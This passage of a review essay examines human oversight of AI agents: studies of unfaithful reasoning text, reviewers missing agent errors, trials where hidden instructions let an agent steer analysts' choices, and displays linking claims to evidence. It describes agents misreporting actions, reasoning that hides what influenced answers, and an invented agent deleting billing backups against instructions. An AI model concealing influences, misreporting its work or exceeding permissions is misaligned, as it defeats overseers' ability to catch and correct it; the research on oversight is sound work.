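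A company therefore shouldn't choose a layout by asking reviewers which one they like. The result is weaker evidence about separate-field records, because the labels here only divided up the model's own reasoning and didn't mark which lines were evidence or who had given permission for anything. Some people do want to inspect reasoning closely. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which develops an interactive display for doing so, eight of the nine experienced users said they sometimes or often review it.

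### Guessing which steps mattered

Readers naturally treat reasoning text as a story in which one step leads to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether the connections people see are the ones that affect what the model writes. They used DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3's reasoning on 15 school maths problems.

To measure the true influence of a sentence, they deleted it, kept everything else before a later "target" sentence, and had the model write the target again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could change the result. In symbols, an earlier sentence s_c influences a target s_t if

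M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c) ≉ s_t

where M is the model, q is the maths problem, and ≉ means "doesn't have the same meaning as". Another language model rated the old and new targets for similarity from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or below counted as a change and 8 or above as no change, and the researchers discarded anything in between.

Each of 80 participants answered 50 questions. They saw the reasoning up to a target sentence and had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the only one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed target would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical education nor experience with AI made a difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that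 sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

Participants scored 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on text from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score was below chance, which suggests that the sentences that looked important in its text tended to be the wrong ones.

In one of the published questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began a different sentence. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but deleting that one made no difference because the model could still find the distance in the problem.

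The example also shows the limits of the measure, which records what the model would write next. A model that writes a different next sentence may still reach the same answer by much the same method, so the experiment doesn't show that people misunderstand why a model gave its final answer. We also can't infer from a low score on school maths how people would do with an agent, whose text refers to files and instructions that a reader can look up. But the experiment does undermine the habit of reading "so" and "because" in such text as reports of cause and effect, which gives some support to Kambhampati and colleagues' objection to calling the text "thinking".

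The narration about the backups contains one such phrase, "since you asked me to free up space, I think it's safe to delete these". A reviewer would assume that the request led the agent to these files. A closer reading wouldn't confirm that, but someone could test it by running the agent again with a different request and checking whether it still proposed deleting the same 14 files.

### When nothing in the text is wrong

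Readers can miss a flaw in the text, such as an omission or a contradiction. Definitions, more time or a clearer layout might help them spot it. Readers can also believe a text that has no visible flaw but doesn't reflect what the model did, and careful reading will not prevent this mistake.

Researchers often estimate how often reasoning text is unfaithful by slipping a hint into a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint affects the model's answer, faithful reasoning text should acknowledge it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, in this way. One classifier, a Claude Sonnet model, rated the models' reasoning faithful in 69.7% of cases. Another, which combined text patterns with a locally run model, rated it faithful in 82.6%. The classifiers presumably used different criteria for acknowledging a hint. Their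 results differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that invited the model to please the user.

An earlier study put the figure for DeepSeek R1 at 39%, but it used different questions, hints and classifiers, so we can't conclude from the higher numbers that models have become more faithful. The higher numbers are also averages over questions with a planted hint. In real work, agents encounter influences that nobody planted, and the rate for those could be higher or lower.

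If hints changed 100 of a model's answers, the reasoning text would fail to acknowledge the hint in about 30 of them by one classifier's figures and about 17 by the other's. These are omissions too, in a sense, but the text can still give a complete and sensible argument for the answer, and a reader who checked every step would find nothing to object to.

Similarly, in the backups case, the agent might have picked the billing folder because a web page it had opened recommended deleting billing records first, while its narration mentions only the full disk and the newer copies. Both reasons it gave could still be true. An event log would show the reviewer that the agent had opened the page, but only another run without the page could show whether it affected the choice.

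## Studies of people reviewing an agent's work

A reviewer can often check an agent's work without relying on its reasoning text. If the agent writes that it put three items in a shopping cart, the reviewer can open the cart. Studies of people overseeing agents suggest how often they make such checks and what they accept as evidence when they don't. Most of these studies are small. They varied the layout, the agent's opinions or the quality of its work rather than its voice, so they provide only indirect evidence about humanlike narration.

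### Small errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave the twelve Magentic-UI users three tasks to run at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart, save a website's tuna appetiser recipes to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding runs that timed out or hit technical problems, the user and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

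The only pizza failure was the case described earlier, in which the log listed three added items but the cart held two. The interface showed the browser next to the log, so checking would have taken seconds. If the verification cost account is right, this user either thought an error was extremely unlikely or didn't think about checking at all.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two users spotted this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

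Nine of the twelve users complained that the plans, text and screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. But some users saw a problem and carried on anyway. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it." That user did nothing despite having found the relevant cue and understood it, which meets all three of Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful monitoring.

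### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
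- The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions behind it, such as that a family buying a museum membership didn't want guest passes.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
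| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People did best with the specification on both right and wrong answers, so a stricter threshold for accepting answers can't explain the result. Easier tasks could explain it, because each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The percentages for wrong answers represent only 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 14 points between two groups of that size, and the gap between the flowchart and the specification was 26 points.

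The specification also took more than two minutes longer. People using it went back to the agent's full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some found it confusing to see requirements without the story that connected them, and one said the context was "very torn apart". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this difficulty might have been useful if it made people think harder. In that case, a version that connected the requirements more smoothly could lose some of the benefit.

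### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did."

It is reasonable to doubt an answer when the process behind it is bad, and six participants found errors or gaps by looking at the process. One saw that the agent had recommended something based on a review without checking whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. But a sensible process is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still misread a page while following it. If an agent carries out each step of a ten-step plan correctly 95% of the time, about 40% of runs will contain an error (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), even though the plan looks equally sensible on every run.

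The flowchart displayed the plan more prominently than the details of each step, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it. Narrated reasoning could have the same weakness. For example, a reviewer who reads "I checked for newer copies to make sure we wouldn't lose anything" learns why the check was a good idea but not what the agent found.

Four participants said the presence of evidence was one reason they accepted a wrong answer. One said the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A record with separate fields could mislead people in the same way if they take a filled evidence row as proof without reading it.

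### Faster and more confident

For their last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Reviewers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text or screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new people each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with a copy of the original. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. People could use a web browser and had about five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

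| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as values of Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

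g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

where M_new and M_old are the averages with each display, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For the time people took to reject a wrong answer, that is 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display (g = 0.18). People caught exactly as many errors as with the old one, and the whole gain came from two right answers that they no longer rejected. The saving in time is uncertain too, since its 95% interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

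When people missed an error, their confidence was 0.85 higher with the new display than with the original, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. That estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and several of them may have come from the same person. If the effect is real, the new display removes a useful warning. With the original display, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones (3.64 compared with 5.05), so a company could have sent the doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about equally sure of both.

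The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers marked the requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed it as met. A green tick only repeated the agent's claim, but a reviewer would naturally read it as the result of a check. In the backups example, this would be like replacing "I think it's safe to delete these" with a ticked box labelled "safe to delete".

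Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to check. Nine of the twelve verified things like the arithmetic, and participants often missed an error in another part of the task. One said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. Many others redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays, and some said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

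### Code that looks fine

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read it, but they still sometimes miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze, physiological signals and opinions. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, and some saw that evidence but misread it.

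Reviewers of written reasoning rarely face the second of those problems. In the experiments with planted contradictions, the evidence was already on the page. A defect in a program, however, may show up only when someone runs it with an unusual input, which the reviewer has to think of. A display can't show such evidence in a separate field unless somebody has run the test.

Reviewers can also trust tests too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who said that code written by an agent is hard to review. One of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is far better than relying on the agent's tone, because a program produces the results. But tests, which the agent sometimes writes itself, cover only the cases that their author thought of.

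Reviewers' expertise may help if they use it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been people who would have struggled anyway.

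An agent that explains itself can still improve people's work overall. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort through emails reported as fraudulent. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono, who works at Microsoft, credits both the agent's explanations and its placing the most urgent emails first. The ordering alone would raise the number found per minute, even if analysts judged individual emails no better. An analyst who copied every verdict of a mostly accurate agent would also score well on accuracy. To learn whether the explanations helped analysts catch the agent's mistakes, we would need to know how accurate they were on the emails it got wrong.

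### Following a coin flip

An agent can also influence people without making a mistake they could catch. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this in October 2026, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* In the trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to estimate whether an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then to recommend expanding or ending the service. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code.

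The analysts had to make four choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare how farms changed over time or compare their levels with statistical adjustments;
- whether to assess only the enrolled farms or the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

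Both options were defensible each time. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also told it to abandon the option if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

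Across the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative (86% versus 14%). If no analyst deliberately opposed the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and half of those choices matched the coin by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

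KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the choices, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, and this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because the cooperative's board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% or 4%, and each choice could move the estimate by several points. A manager who scrutinised only the recommendation would have missed most of the agent's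 influence on it.

#### What the analysts said afterwards

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people asked for their reasons may see no need to say who thought of them. Following the agent may also have been sensible when either option was acceptable. But a company can't rely on such explanations to find out which decisions a person made independently. A log of who first proposed each option would be more informative.

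The same problem affects estimates of how people and agents divide their work. Anthropic used a classifier to attribute the decisions in coding sessions to the user or to Claude. It attributed to users about 70% of decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry it out. The analysts' four choices were of the first type, and a classifier might well have attributed to the analysts choices that were decided by a coin flip.

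Neither option in the trial was wrong, so it has no hit rate or false alarm rate from which to calculate d′. It measured influence rather than missed errors. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which advisers with a hidden aim steered people towards a worse option, and most people still found the advisers helpful.

The agent may have prevented many errors. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. But only 11 people worked without the agent, so the percentages represent about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (新智元, 2026), from another Chinese outlet, reports that those 11 chose to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the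 rest in other ways.

The trial also did not test whether the agent's manner mattered. Every analyst worked with an agent that argued in conversation for one option, and none saw the same arguments in an impersonal list or alongside the case for the other side. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, used a single task with artificial data, and registered their plan after 17 people had started. However, KIberblick reports that the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs when it was not told to take a side. Analysts at different companies who follow the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

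### Stepping in along the way

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) looked at why people interrupt an agent while it is browsing the web. People sometimes stepped in because the agent had ignored a requirement, such as a $100 price limit for shoes, or was stuck repeating the same action. Sometimes they took over parts of a page that the agent handled badly, such as dropdown menus. They also stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, particularly one they couldn't undo or one on a task they had already had to repeat. People differed a good deal in how closely they supervised, from those who left the agent alone to those who worked alongside it.

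Most of these triggers were visible on the screen. It is easier to notice an agent clicking the same button five times than picking the wrong date. A record of interruptions includes only the problems people noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

*ReUseIt* (2025) avoids that difficulty by starting from known failures. Participants inspected three web tasks that agents had failed to complete, and offered guidance to help the agent recover. One source of trouble was that the agent didn't clearly interpret words such as "first", "top" or "most recent" in an instruction. However, looking for the cause of a known failure is easier than deciding whether anything went wrong, and the study can't count false alarms because it included no successful runs.

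Involving people earlier, when the agent is still planning, has mixed results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people could edit an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then supervise the steps. Their involvement helped fix poor plans and wrong actions, and the agent was more accurate when people took part in the execution. But their edits could make a good plan worse, and taking part did not make their trust match the agent's performance any better.

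Making a good plan worse is the planning equivalent of a false alarm. A person who feels obliged to change something will repair some bad plans and spoil some good ones, without being any better at telling them apart. The benefit of involving people in planning therefore depends on how often the agent's first plan is bad, and should shrink as agents improve.

Explanations of a plan can help when people can check the plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at evaluating its plans but had little effect on their trust. These were formal planning problems, where fixed rules determine which steps are allowed, so an explanation could plausibly save people some of the work of checking, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. Refining a plan could also increase people's trust in the model, even though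 its ability to plan had not improved.

### From judging answers to judging actions

The agents in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last two studies clicked and searched, but reviewers judged only whether the answer to a question was right. Much like people reading an ordinary chatbot's reasoning, the reviewers took a sensible account as a sign of a correct result, checked the parts that were easy to check, and overlooked what the agent had left out. There is no obvious reason why a person approving a deletion or a payment would behave differently.

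Still, actions can be easier to check than answers. A person who doesn't know the population of Brazil has to find a source and decide whether to believe it, but anyone can count the items in a cart. The software can also record which button the agent pressed without asking the agent. In the cart case, the user believed the text even though the right answer was on the same screen, which suggests that the record has to be where the reviewer is already looking.

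Judging an agent's actions also involves asking whether they were permitted. An agent can accurately state which files it deleted and why, even if it wasn't authorised to delete them. None of the three trace studies counted unauthorised actions, but a separate experiment with four approval interfaces did look at permission.

The error rate also matters. Half of the answers in the last trace study were wrong, whereas most requests from a working agent are presumably sound. Under the earlier rule (pL > k), a reviewer who expects half of the actions to be wrong should be willing to spend ten times as long on a check as one who expects one in 20 to be wrong, if a mistake would do equal harm in both cases. Reviewers at work may therefore check much less than participants in these studies did, except where a mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo.

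Finally, people change their minds about what they want. One Magentic-UI user noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Others added items to an order after seeing the menu, including the user whose cart came up short. A colleague who compared that cart with the original request for a pizza would have called the fries an unauthorised purchase, even though the user had asked for them a few minutes after making that request.

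## Displays that separate claims from evidence

The specification display for web agents, with its ticked requirements, was one of several attempts to divide an AI's account into parts that people can check. Other displays attach evidence to each claim. Most of these show only the claims and the evidence, but an agent can also make a bad deletion because another part of its argument is faulty.

### The parts of an argument

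The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into six parts. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, explain these parts using a city's debate about protected bike lanes. The last column applies them to the invented agent's plan to delete old backups.

| Part | Function | Bike lanes | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The city should add protected bike lanes | These backups are no longer needed |
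| Data (or grounds) | Gives evidence for the claim | Streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries | Newer copies exist for 11 of the 14 files |
| Warrant | Connects the data to the claim | Safer infrastructure reduces crashes | Nobody needs a backup that has a newer copy |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Safety studies and design guidelines | The company's policy on old backups |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Especially on busy urban corridors | Probably |
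| Rebuttal | Gives conditions in which the claim fails | Not where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access | Unless the old version holds records that the new one lacks |

The data in the last column cover only 11 of the 14 files, but the warrant could fail for all 14. If someone accidentally erased the April invoices in May, a copy from June won't contain them. A reviewer could confirm every line of the file listing and still approve a bad deletion. People often leave warrants unstated, so a display that only rearranges an agent's sentences may not include the warrant.

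GroundWork, a system for building arguments from documents, marks such unstated warrants as inferred. In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of supporting evidence and four opposing ones, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and a trial in patients had found no added benefit. None of the papers states the warrant that what works in mice should work in people. Vink and colleagues wrote this scenario to show what the system can do, so it isn't a test of whether users would notice the problem.

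Some approval screens show whether an action is permitted separately from the argument for it, because an agent can argue well for a deletion that the manager has forbidden. Toulmin's six parts of an argument don't include permission, since his warrant is a rule for drawing a conclusion, not a licence to act.

### From prose to linked claims

Before a display can link claims to evidence, something has to find them in the text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a system that does this for an AI that answers questions about scientific papers. It works in five steps:

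1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. Each must be a single statement that makes sense by itself and that someone could check.
2. Software searches the paper for sentences that resemble each claim and stores them, with the sentences around them, as possible evidence.
3. When a user asks a question, one model answers it and another divides the answer into claims and evidence. The software then highlights them in the answer.
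4. The system selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
5. The screen shows the paired claims on teal cards and the relevant claims that the answer omitted on red ones. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer included.

The search in the second step uses cosine similarity, as does a later check on the answer's evidence. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The software then calculates

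similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the square root of a · a. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. PaperTrail treats a sentence as possible evidence if it scores above 0.75, and flags evidence in an answer as possibly unsupported if it scores below 0.55.

However, similar sentences can contradict each other. "Newer copies exist for 11 of the 14 files" and "Newer copies exist for all 14 files" would probably get a high score, so this check is better at catching evidence that has no source than at catching a wrong number.

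The red cards address omissions, which readers in *Critical or Compliant?* missed more often than other errors. PaperTrail can show the missing claim because it has the original papers for comparison. A similar display for the backup agent could treat the manager's message as a source and show "Leave billing alone" on a red card, because the agent's narration never mentions it.

But the card can appear only if the model finds the claim. PaperTrail's method recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in 50 biomedical abstracts. It recovered 62% of the claims that an older language model had written for a set of paragraphs. These tests covered finding claims but not linking them.

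### Less trust but no more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against critics. While editing, participants could ask an AI about the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler display that showed the matching passage from a paper when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

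| | Simpler display | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

Trust fell by 0.54 points (d = 0.44), but people edited the drafts about as much as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations. Learning a new interface may have distracted people from editing. People may have become more sceptical of the AI but relied on PaperTrail to flag any problems. Or the display may have made some people rely on the AI more and others less, leaving the average unchanged.

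They also point to time and effort. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half complained about the lack of time, and one said they had "depended on the AI more" because of it. The researchers excluded another 12 people who had finished the study, some because slow responses had kept them from using the system properly.

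A simpler possible explanation is that PaperTrail's cards described the AI's answers to questions, not the draft people were editing. A red card might have prompted someone to look for the same gap in the draft, but nothing on the screen marked the draft's unsupported claims.

The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because some of it may reflect irritation with the display rather than doubts about particular claims. With both displays, people who gave lower usability ratings also trusted the AI less (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73), and PaperTrail was the less usable of the two. The researchers acknowledge that participants may not have distinguished the AI from the interface.

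#### What an edit count can measure

The measure of reliance was

reliance = 1 − LD(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

where x is the AI's draft, y is the edited version, and |x| and |y| are their lengths in words. LD, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The researchers ignored common words such as "the" but kept words such as "not".

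This reliance score measures how much people rewrite, not whether they find errors. Suppose a draft contains 150 words that count toward the score, and one of them is a wrong number. Someone who corrects only that number scores 1 − 1/150, or 0.993. Someone who misses it but replaces 30 other words for style scores 0.80 and seems much less reliant on the AI. If the draft had no errors, a person who checked every sentence and a person who read none of them could both score 1.

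Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the measure to record editing and did not assess whether the edits made the texts more accurate. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people find errors without changing their scores. The experiment could also have missed a moderate change in editing. If each person's two scores were unrelated, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 between the averages.

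### Steps, code and graphs

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did measure whether people found errors. They showed 125 university students ten AI solutions each to school maths problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit. Students said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

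- plain text, with all the steps on one page;
- interactive text, with buttons that revealed one step at a time;
- a program-like form, in which each step was a line of simplified code;
- a graph, in which arrows joined the quantities in the problem to the results.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
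| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like form | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The graph scored highest on the first measure, 12.1 points above plain text. Interactive text, which kept the reasoning in sentences, scored 7.1 points above plain text, and the three interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another. The evidence for turning reasoning into a graph is therefore weaker than the evidence for making the display interactive.

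Even the gain from the "interactive" display may come mostly from its other features. The display also kept the problem in view in a second panel, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. If the list showed $50 and a step used $15, a reader could see the mismatch without pressing a button. Because the experiment changed content as well as layout, it can't show which addition helped.

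Because 90% of the solutions were wrong, a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The whole gain could also come from students being readier to reject solutions. For example, readers of plain text who rejected 73% of wrong solutions and 22% of right ones would score 73.5%. Readers of the graph who rejected 89% and 43% would score about 86%. Both groups would be about equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4.

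The results for identifying the faulty step make this explanation less likely. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected it for no particular reason would usually name a step that wasn't the faulty one. But a student who became more willing to reject solutions might also name a step that had already seemed slightly odd. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little information about false alarms.

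The paper's statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = .004) for three different measures (accuracy, identifying the wrong step, and time), which is very unlikely. The separate comparisons with plain text still favour all three interactive displays on accuracy, though the result for interactive text is only narrowly significant (p = .047).

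These students had everything they needed to check the solutions, since the problem was on the screen and the arithmetic was easy. If an agent claims that a server holds newer copies, however, a graph could show which conclusions depend on that claim, but the reviewer would still have to look at the server or a record of it to check.

### Understanding reasoning without judging it better

A display can also make reasoning easier to follow without changing people's verdicts. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had one model sort another model's raw reasoning text into four phases and summarise each one. The phases were defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. One display showed the phases as blocks and another showed them as a timeline, and people could open either to read the original text.

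Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They described the model's strategy better with the new displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text. They also found the blocks significantly less demanding than the raw text, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the new displays. But 17 people judged the model's answer correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline.

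The problems were too easy to reveal a difference. One asked how many hair clips a girl had sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to such questions, so the result doesn't rule out that the displays could help with harder ones. Not every measure of understanding improved. When asked where the model became confident in its answer, 13 people were right with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline.

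The value of showing reasoning as a picture may depend on the task. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) describes an experiment called Graphionale, which found that the effect of graphical rationales on calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, varied with the kind of task. It also cites research in which highlighting the key facts in a model's reasoning could help people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive, which suggests a change in response bias.

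### A graph of an agent's work

The displays described so far compare text with other text. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) instead links an agent's claims to records of its actions. The system runs alongside the agent and builds a three-layer graph.

| Layer | What it contains | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls and their results | Software copies them from the session |
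| Evidence nodes | An action with its result, or an object such as a file or chart | A model groups the records |
| Workflow nodes | Phases of the work, such as inspecting or validating, and claims | A model groups the evidence nodes |

Arrows between the nodes have labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In the backup case, a reviewer could start from the claim that the files are no longer needed and follow a "supports" arrow back to the file listing. Opening the listing would show that only 11 of the 14 files have newer copies. The manager's message might have a "frames" arrow, which marks a requirement that sets the context for later work.

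In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to an existing software library, and the function passed its first test. The agent checked how similar functions handled missing points only after that test, then corrected its own function and ran another test. Its final message reported one passing test run, while the graph separated the two stages and showed which test covered which behaviour. A reviewer could use the graph to see how far the tests supported the agent's claim to have finished.

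But nobody has shown that reviewers use it that way. Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions, the route-finding task and an analysis of air pollution, but don't test whether it helps people catch errors or saves them time. They also leave for future work whether the system would draw the same graph if it processed the same session twice.

That matters because a model draws the arrows. LEDGER's developers warn that the parts the model infers may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records accessible. A reviewer can discover that an arrow is wrong by opening the file listing, but not by stopping at the label "supports".

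### Clutter, wrong links and lost context

Separating an account into parts takes up space. One PaperTrail user with a small laptop complained that its nested windows left room for "only a line or two at a time". Under the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when pL > k, a display helps if it reduces k, the effort of checking. A link that replaces a ten-minute search easily reduces that effort, but a link that a reviewer must find among thirty coloured cards may not.

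Mistakes in linking claims to evidence can waste the time that correct links save. PaperTrail's users couldn't easily tell whether an "unsupported" flag meant that the AI had made something up or that the system had failed to find the source. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, ten of them unsupported. A display flags eight of those ten, but also flags nine of the 90 supported claims because it misses their sources. More than half of its 17 flags are then false, and a reviewer who investigates the first few may ignore the rest. A link to the wrong evidence could be worse than a false flag, because it makes the claim look supported and so gives the reviewer a reason not to check it.

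Splitting text into single claims can also remove context people need to interpret them. "The files are safe to delete once the accountant has signed off" could become "The files are safe to delete". PaperTrail's instructions require each extracted claim to be faithful to the original, which should prevent this if the model follows them. But one participant thought language models often make errors by "stripping context", and wanted more help finding the original passage.

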